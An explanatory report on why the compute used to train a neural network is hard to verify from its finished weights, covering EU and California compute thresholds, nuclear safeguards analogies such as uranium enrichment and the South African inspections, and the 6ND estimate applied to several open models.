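# Why the compute used to train a neural network is hard to verify from its finished weights

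## Training compute, weights and the rules that depend on the count

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union and California use this total to decide which models fall under the strictest parts of their AI laws, and some treaty proposals would cap it worldwide. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. The weights contain no reliable record of how much compute the training used. If the developer who trained the model reports a total that is too low, an inspector checking the claim will struggle to prove this from the weights alone. Technical papers often call the developer the prover and the inspector the verifier.

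### How training produces a file of weights

A neural network is a long mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them or more. When training starts, the weights are random and the network's output is noise.

The developer then cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network in batches. For each position in the text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software compares these guesses with the token that really came next and works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction. In its simplest form the rule is

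new weight = old weight − η × g

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and η, the learning rate, is a small number that controls the size of the step. If a weight stands at 0.500, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. It replaces the old one in memory, and the next batch begins.

A run repeats this step many times. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, training took 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Developers save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't have to start over after a crash. The last copy becomes the model. The earlier values are lost, except in any checkpoints the developer keeps.

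Developers train modern models in phases. Pre-training is the long first phase, which uses general data. Post-training covers the later phases that refine the model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. All the phases normally adjust the same weights, and the finished file contains only their combined result.

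### An amount and a speed

The unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the pair that neural networks repeatedly perform, as two FLOP. The total grows with the number of weights and the number of tokens. Training the original transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, far below the thresholds in current law.

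FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed, which is what chip makers advertise. The legal limits on training apply to the total number of operations. Policy writing often confuses the two, so Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, advises lawmakers to write "FLOP" for the total.

Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a version of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, from chip speed and training time. The training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip. A V100 can reach 125 trillion FLOP/s, but chips in a training run lose time to memory and network delays, so Epoch AI assumes that they averaged 30% of that. Multiplying this speed by the training time gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same pace, a single V100 would need about 85,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 of them would need about ten months. A smaller cluster could reach the same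 total by running for longer, so the size of a data centre does not show how much compute went into any one model.

### The rules that use the total

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, and so classes it as a model with "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

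Providers count their own training compute. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text of the act as of 27 July 2026. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the notification must include the provider's compute estimate and the method behind it. A provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

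The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its requirements for "high-risk" systems, but the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement of that chapter began a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal news service.

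The Commission also need not wait for a provider to come forward. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, a scientific panel may alert the Commission's AI Office when the panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, and people who work with AI companies can report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A false declaration is therefore risky. But the provider still supplies the documents, and access to the model helps settle a disputed compute total only if an examiner can work out the total from the model.

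California's limit is ten times higher. The state enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

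SB 53 requires a transparency report to list details such as the languages the model supports, but not the number of training operations. In practice, a developer applies the threshold to itself, and one that concludes it used 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, has no transparency report in which to show its calculation. The act treats weights as something to secure against theft and tampering, and does not use them as evidence of how much compute was used in training.

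The legislature anticipated this difficulty when it wrote SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider how well outsiders can check who falls under them, and aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes its general approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

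Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had already used the 10^26 figure in nearly the same words. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more operations than that, or with more than 10^23 if the models learned mainly from biological sequences. It also had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would use the 10^26 threshold again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws, according to the same outlet's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

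### How many models are over the line

Researchers once routinely published the number of operations used to train their models. Heim notes that this has become less common, probably for competitive reasons, and that recent figures are mostly outsiders' estimates. Kumar and Manning (2025) used such estimates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two were above California's threshold of 10^26. They expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold and between 45 and 148 above California's by the end of 2028.

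Commentators disagree about whether any model meets the threshold in California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts placed a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. A Brookings explainer on the same law stated that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Brookings is almost certainly wrong, since the threshold, 10^26, is only ten times higher than a line that some thirty models had already crossed, but correcting the error requires estimates.

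Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for those estimates. Where a developer has published the relevant details, the interval allows an error of a factor of 3 in either direction. The factor rises to 10 where analysts have to fill larger gaps with assumptions, and to 31 where they rely almost entirely on plausible ranges. If a model has an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and an error factor of 10, its true total could be 3 × 10^24, which is below both legal limits, or 3 × 10^26, which is above both.

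### Why compute, and why a treaty needs more than reports

Heim's case for regulating compute despite these difficulties is largely practical. Models that take more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. The total is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, while there is still time to protect the model against theft. Ten times the compute costs roughly ten times the money, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. A developer who cuts compute to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Heim would use the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, and the findings would determine what happens next. Compute is only loosely linked to risk, however. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack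 than comparable American ones.

Heim also lists external verifiability as an advantage, but the argument is about companies that rent out computing power. They can measure how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data. This measurement happens during the training run, so it doesn't help an inspector who is given the weights file afterwards.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also bases its case for compute on physical facts. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board states that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

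Self-reports are much weaker evidence between rival states than within one country. A domestic regulator can order a company to produce documents, protect employees who speak up and take the company to court if it lies. Under a treaty that capped training compute, neither state could count on having such powers in the other's territory. Each might gain an advantage by exceeding the cap while the other respected it, and each would know that the other had the same incentive, so a signed declaration would give very little assurance. This also hurts a state that complies, because it can't show that it did. The Board therefore includes letting states demonstrate compliance among the purposes of verification, along with catching and deterring violations.

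Governments have started to ask for outside checks on AI developers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI, which Britain will pursue through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a California executive order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The state published AI safety recommendations on 18 November, including ongoing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Burnham's guardrail concerns how developers manage risk, not how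 many operations they ran. But where a developer's duties begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, someone has to establish the total to determine whether those duties apply.

### The inspector's question

Suppose a law or treaty limits training compute to L, and a developer declares a total below that. An inspector receives only the finished weights and whatever is needed to run them. The inspector has no logs or earlier checkpoints and cannot visit the data centre. Can the inspector tell from the weights whether the true total, C, was above or below L?

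The inspector only needs a test that distinguishes files above the limit from files below it, not the exact value of C. The test must still work when the developer knows about it and can alter the file before handing it over. Clearing a model above the limit would defeat the rule, and flagging a compliant model would mean accusing an honest developer of cheating, which could end a treaty between rival states.

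A rough method might be enough for a model whose total is a thousand times below the limit, but totals near the limit are harder to check. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^25 would have understated the total by a factor of a little over three. Epoch AI allows for almost that much error even in its estimates for models whose developers have published the training details.

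## What a uranium sample tells an inspector, and what it does not

Researchers who study AI treaties often look to nuclear arms control, where international inspectors have checked states' declarations for more than fifty years. The nearest nuclear counterpart to a file of weights is a sample of enriched uranium. Both result from a long, expensive process that the inspector did not watch. But a laboratory can measure the regulated property of uranium, its enrichment, from the sample itself, and physics sets a minimum on the work needed to produce that sample. It is harder to work out how much enriched uranium a country has made in total, and inspectors have needed records and evidence from the plants to do it.

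### Measuring the enrichment level

Uranium has several isotopes, which differ slightly in mass. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the only natural isotope that can sustain the fast chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and a sample's enrichment level is that share. Reactor fuel is typically enriched to 3 to 5%, according to a glossary from Centrus Energy, an enrichment company. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but lower levels can work. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) puts the uranium in South Africa's first weapon at only about 80%. Inspectors class uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

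An inspector can measure the enrichment level without opening the container. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of 185.7 kiloelectronvolts as it decays, and a detector held against the container's wall counts them. If the uranium is thick enough, gamma rays from deep inside never get out, so the count depends on the share of uranium-235, not on the total amount of uranium. A test method from the standards organisation ASTM covers levels from 0.2%, typical of enrichment waste, to 97.5%.

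For a more exact figure, inspectors send a few grams to a laboratory with a mass spectrometer, which gives the atoms an electric charge and sorts them by mass. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that ordinary laboratories and inspections should be able to achieve. For HEU in a mass spectrometer, the standard error in the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 0.07%. For a sample enriched to 90%, this makes the error in the enrichment less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

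Gamma-ray detectors are less precise. Their target uncertainties are roughly 2 to 3% of the reading for highly enriched uranium and 2 to 7% for reactor-grade material, rising to about 20% for depleted uranium inside a thick steel cylinder. A reading of 90% enrichment could be off by two or three points, but the detector can still easily distinguish bomb material from reactor fuel.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check the dust for uranium particles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA took such samples at three suspected sites in Iran. All three had particles of processed uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. Such particles can reveal an activity that a state denied, but not how many kilograms of uranium passed through the building.

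Uranium enriched to 90% can be used in a weapon however it was made, so an inspector can judge a sample without knowing its history. The compute thresholds in AI law apply to how much compute was used to train a model, which no instrument can measure from the finished weights.

### Accounting for the kilograms

Uranium also has mass, and apart from extremely slow decay it does not disappear. Inspectors can therefore take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. If the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, someone has to explain it.

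The weighing is very accurate. The IAEA's target for a large platform scale is a standard error of 0.07%, about 10 kg on a 14-tonne cylinder of uranium. The amounts that worry the IAEA for nuclear weapons are not much larger than that. Baker reports that its threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, an estimate of what one bomb requires, and that critics think a bomb could take several times less.

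A state might divert nuclear material by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from many. Inspectors check for the first by making quick, rough measurements of a large number of containers, and for the second by measuring a random selection with more sensitive methods. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Seals and cameras mean that inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these safeguards.

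None of this applies to weights. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves the store 25 kg lighter, but when an employee copies a model, the original file is unchanged, so an auditor has no gap to find. The copy's new owner also has a fully trained model without having trained it. An inspector who counted models could count the same training run twice, or miss it altogether.

### The work behind a kilogram

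To enrich uranium, an operator first turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A centrifuge splits the gas into two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. A plant links many such machines, so that each takes over where another left off. Natural uranium goes in as feed, and enriched product and depleted waste come out. (Nuclear engineers call the waste "tails".)

Both the uranium and the uranium-235 must add up. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste, and let f, p and w be their shares of uranium-235. Then F = P + W and fF = pP + wW, which together give

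F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90% U-235 from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaving waste at 0.3%. It needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, and produces about 217 kg of waste.

The amount of effort is less obvious, because the same machine changes the enrichment level by different amounts depending on what goes into it. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941, as Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain. He gave each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends on how well separated its isotopes are:

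V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer, and it is closely related to entropy, the physical measure of disorder. The separative work is the total value coming out minus the value going in:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units, or SWU. SWU measure the effort that went into enrichment, roughly as FLOP measure the effort that went into training. In the example, V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich give 5,360 SWU for 27.8 kg at the same levels, which is also about 193 SWU per kilogram.

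The inspector may not know how much uranium-235 the operator left in the waste, so the table repeats the calculation for three levels. The last is the average that Cochran reports for South Africa's pilot enrichment plant.

| Uranium-235 left in the waste | Natural uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 kg | 227 SWU |
| 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 0.456% | 351 kg | 161 SWU |

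An operator who extracts more of the uranium-235 from the feed does more work and uses less uranium. The work differs by a factor of 1.4 between the extremes in the table. However much natural uranium is available, producing a kilogram at 90% takes at least about 130 SWU. Even Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute allow for a larger error than that factor of 1.4.

The minimum still applies if a state splits the enrichment between plants. A plant that starts with fuel at 3.3% instead of natural uranium, and again leaves 0.3% in the waste, needs only 74 SWU to make 1 kg at 90%. But it uses about 30 kg of fuel, which took 119 SWU to produce, so the total is still 193 SWU. The inspector can use the sample to estimate the total work fairly well, but not to identify who did it.

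Operators can do more work than the minimum. The formula assumes that a plant never mixes streams of different enrichment levels, since mixing undoes work. But South Africa blended some of its HEU with weaker uranium to make reactor fuel, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Cochran calculates that a tonne of fuel at 3.25% takes about 2,960 SWU to enrich directly. Making a tonne at the same enrichment level by blending with natural uranium requires 28.4 kg of uranium at 90%, which took nearly 4,600 SWU to produce at South Africa's average waste level.

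Still, a minimum is what an inspector needs most. A cheat who wants to appear to be under a limit will understate the work, and a firm minimum above the declared figure proves the declaration false. Neural networks have no known equivalent. A weight of 0.498 is the same number whether the developer reached it in one step or a million, or copied it from another file. Better training methods also reduce the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of performance, whereas a better centrifuge does not reduce the SWU in a kilogram of product.

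Better equipment does reduce the electricity needed for enrichment. Older plants that pushed the gas through porous barriers used 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 50 for centrifuges, according to Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*. The kilogram in the example could therefore have taken from about 10,000 to more than 480,000 kilowatt-hours. A uranium sample would be of little help to inspectors enforcing a treaty limit on that electricity either.

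### Looking for a country's past production

The formula gives the work per kilogram, so an inspector who wants a country's total also has to know how many kilograms it made, including any it has hidden. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) looked for physical evidence of that quantity. States can hand over operating records, but Fetter points out that people who know a plant well could invent a consistent false history for it. A state hiding HEU could claim, for example, that it had made reactor fuel requiring the same feed and separative work.

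A state can easily pass off a weapons plant as a civilian one. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a plant sized to make a year's fuel for one large reactor, 27,500 kg of uranium enriched to 3.3%, could instead make 565 kg enriched to 90%, enough for 20 bombs. Both jobs require the same plant capacity, and centrifuges arranged for one can be rearranged for the other.

Fetter proposed measuring the uranium-234 in an enrichment plant's waste. The weight of the waste and its uranium-235 content are not enough to show what the plant made, because a tonne at 0.2% uranium-235 could be left over from 5.5 kg of weapons uranium or from 220 kg of reactor fuel at 3%. Natural uranium also contains traces of uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235, and a plant that enriches to a high level removes slightly more of it. Fetter calculates that waste at 0.2% uranium-235 would contain 7.19 parts per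 million of uranium-234 if the plant had been making fuel at 3%, and 6.41 if it had been making uranium at 90%. A mass spectrometer can easily detect this 11% difference.

The uranium-234 content of natural ore also varies by more than 10% from place to place, so the inspector needs a sample of the original ore or the product as well. A plant that drew off fuel and HEU at the same time would leave waste with an intermediate value, which would be consistent with more than one production history. A state could also hide the waste, although concealing a tenth of American HEU production would have meant hiding 100,000 tons of it.

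For plutonium, the other main bomb material, the evidence is in the reactor. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons instead strike the permanent graphite or steel parts of the core and turn traces of calcium and nickel into long-lived radioactive isotopes. The more neutrons the core has absorbed over its lifetime, the more of these isotopes it contains. Fetter expected that inspectors with samples from several dozen points and a computer model of the reactor could estimate its lifetime plutonium production to within about 10%. They could not easily tell whether the operator had used some of the neutrons to make tritium, another weapons material.

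So the best physical evidence of past production comes from waste and machinery and not from the finished material. Weights have no built-in odometer.

### How inspectors checked South Africa

In the early 1990s, the IAEA had to reconstruct South Africa's history of producing nuclear material. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. It submitted a list of its nuclear material that October, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. South Africa did not disclose the weapons until March 1993, when the check was well under way.

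The country's pilot plant had produced all of the country's HEU between January 1978 and November 1989, with interruptions. The inspectors could accurately measure the HEU in front of them. To find out whether there had ever been more, they compared the uranium-235 that had entered the plant with the amounts in the product and the waste. The IAEA's 1992 report notes an "apparent discrepancy" in this balance. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product carefully, but had no formal program for measuring the waste because they saw little financial value in it.

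Most of the uranium was in that waste. Cochran quotes South African estimates of about 371 tonnes, with an average of 0.456% uranium-235 and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. The error looks tiny until one applies it to 371 tonnes, where it comes to 263 kg of uranium-235. At two standard deviations, the usual margin, the uncertainty is 526 kg, or 21 times the amount that the IAEA associates with one bomb. (Cochran's abstract prints 256 kg, apparently with two digits swapped, since the calculations in the article use 526.)

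South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of this. Cochran estimated that the country had made the equivalent of 735 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, give or take 53 kg, enough for twelve bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima. The 53 kg margin is much narrower than the waste measurements alone would justify.

The inspectors could still do the check because South Africa had kept many of its records longer than required. Safeguards agreements required states to keep them for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. They covered transfers of material, the operation of individual stages of the plant and, from 1980, its electricity use. The inspectors compared these records with one another over the plant's fifteen years, concentrating on periods when output had fluctuated.

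The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that inspectors had examined many thousands of documents by September 1993. Technical reports from the plant described chemical losses peculiar to its process, which had lowered its output. South African staff explained other oddities, and the discrepancy shrank substantially. The IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. The check on low-enriched uranium was still unfinished, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

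PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from an American national laboratory, includes an enrichment specialist who helped check South Africa's declaration. He recalls that a uranium-235 balance was impossible because almost all the material was in the waste, so he used the operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could reasonably have produced. He learned the declared figure only after giving his answer, which makes the agreement between the two fairly strong evidence. But he also says that without the help of the plant's scientists and operators "we would've had no chance".

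South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted the world to believe it. A developer hiding a training run would have no reason to keep fifteen years of logs or to give the inspector access to the engineers who could explain them.

### Sites that nobody declared

South Africa showed inspectors the right plant, but Baker, who reviewed the history of nuclear verification for lessons about AI, finds that the IAEA's worst failures concerned places it didn't know about. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements failed to reveal, even though the agreements were in force at the time. The agreements were designed to verify peaceful use at declared sites. Experts whom Baker cites suggest that the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any undeclared ones.

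After Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, governments agreed to give the IAEA stronger powers through an add-on called the Additional Protocol. Inspectors can take samples almost anywhere in a country that has accepted it. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system, but that system has rarely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while under it.

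Even with these powers, the IAEA depends mainly on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. It is also slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend quickly once the political will was there. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large AI data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.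 The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

The main doubt in the study is whether governments will accept inspections as intrusive as those for nuclear weapons, since they currently give AI security a lower priority. The study's technical case relies on mechanisms built into the chips, with inspectors visiting data centres to check that nobody has removed or altered them. It does not depend on working out the training compute from a finished model.

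## What the model file shows directly: size, but not length of training

For most language models, a good estimate of training compute requires only the number of weights and the number of tokens processed in training. An inspector can count the weights in the file, but the file doesn't record the number of tokens, which can differ by a factor of more than a hundred between models of nearly the same size.

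### Six operations per weight per token

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed during training. D includes repeats, so training on 2 trillion tokens four times makes D 8 trillion. A dense model, the simplest kind, uses all its weights to process every token.

A network predicts the next token by running a forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A tiny layer with four inputs and three outputs has 12 weights, and needs 12 multiplications and about 12 additions. That is about 2 FLOP per weight, or 2N FLOP per token for a network with N weights.

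During training, the software must also find the slope of the error for every weight. It starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, doing two calculations at each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which gives the slopes. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs for the layer before. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so this backward pass costs about 4N. Moving the weights adds little, because it happens only once per batch. The total is 6N per token, and the training compute C for the whole run is

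C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formula. We can test it on the original transformer, which has about 151 million weights, excluding the tables that turn input tokens into numbers. Its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 6.97 × 10^18.

The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare each token with earlier ones in the same passage, because these comparisons have no weights of their own. From the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, the extra arithmetic as a share of 6N is the passage length divided by 12 times the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). For a width of 4,096, the extra is about 8% with passages of 4,096 tokens and 67% with passages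 of 32,768. Developers usually keep the long passages for a short final stage. For Qwen3, a family of open models from China, that stage used hundreds of billions of tokens out of 36 trillion, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

A developer can also do more arithmetic than the formula assumes and end up with the same weights. To save memory, some training software discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the total from about 6 to about 8 FLOP per weight per token. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula would then take 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold if the repeated arithmetic counts toward it.

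### What is in the file

A weights file consists mostly of large tables of numbers, with a short header that lists each table's dimensions and number format. Counting the entries in the tables gives the exact number of weights, N. The model card for *MiniCPM5-1B*, a small open model, reports 1,080,632,832 weights, and anyone who downloads the file can check that figure.

The file's size alone gives a good estimate of how many weights a model has. The weights of Liquid AI's *LFM2-350M-Math* take up 709 megabytes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, that is about 354 million weights.

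Training doesn't make the file any bigger. Each update overwrites the previous values of the weights, so a two-byte number takes up two bytes whether training runs for one step or a billion. Pythia is a family of models that researchers use to study training, and its developers published checkpoints from the whole run. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists checkpoints from step 0, when the weights were still random, to step 143,000, with 2 million tokens per step. The version with 6.9 billion weights has the same number of weights at every checkpoint, while the compute used to reach the checkpoint rises from nothing at step 0 to 8 × 10^16 FLOP after one step and 1.2 × 10^22 at the end.

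A developer can state the token count in the model's documentation, but the inspector then has to rely on that declaration. Even an honest developer's declarations can conflict. The announcement of Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* gives 19 trillion training tokens, while the model card for *LFM2.5-230M-Base*, the version before post-training, gives 28 trillion. One figure is probably a mistake or out of date. Using the higher figure raises the compute estimate by almost half, and an inspector can't tell which is right by counting the weights.

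### Same size, different compute

The table applies the formula to five open models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. The token counts for OLMo 3 and Llama 3 come from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), and the count for Llama 2 comes from Meta's paper introducing the model.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.29 trillion | 41 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
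| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Qwen3-8B has 16% more weights than Pythia but took almost 150 times as much compute to train. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, one of its criteria for a general-purpose model, falls between Llama 2 and OLMo 3 in the table, although the two models have almost the same number of weights.

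A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The Qwen3 developers trained all their models on the same 36 trillion tokens, including one with 0.6 billion weights. Training that model on 60,000 tokens per weight took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Llama 2 7B, which has nearly twelve times as many weights.

### Guessing the number of tokens

An inspector who knows N but not D might try to estimate D by assuming the developer chose sensibly. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many, and a size in between gives the lowest error. If every developer chose that size, N would determine D.

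Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and estimated the best size for each budget in three ways. All three suggested that, as the budget increases, weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They recommended 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion. These results led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight.

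To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had seen 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on almost every test, including a broad exam of academic knowledge, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60%. (The pair is also a warning for inspectors, since one file is four times the size of the other and the compute was the same.)

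If a model is trained on 20 tokens per weight, D is 20N and the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², which needs only the weight count. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, this gives 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, while the estimate from the published token count is 94 times as high. The formula is too low by a factor equal to the actual number of tokens per weight divided by 20, which is 225 for Qwen3-8B and 3,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model.

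Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, released in March 2026, is further off still. Its developer had trained an earlier model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens and extended this to 28 trillion, or 80,000 tokens per weight. The rule of thumb would have stopped at 7 billion tokens, 4,000 times fewer. (Most of the model's layers use a different design from a standard transformer's, so 6ND is a rougher estimate here, but nowhere near rough enough to explain a gap like that.)

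These small models are far below the thresholds for the strictest rules, but the same mistake matters for larger ones. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a compute-optimal model reaches about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, at 280 billion weights. A dense model trained on as many tokens as Qwen3 would reach it with 47 billion weights. An inspector using the 20-token rule would estimate that this model took 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and conclude that it was below the threshold.

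The rule also doesn't set a minimum, unlike the separative work required for a kilogram of enriched uranium. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, so the rule overstates its compute by a factor of about 12. Developers at the time were following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into more weights. Hoffmann and colleagues later traced much of their disagreement with that study to its use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. The recommended ratio therefore changed within two years, and an inspector would need to know which advice the developer had followed.

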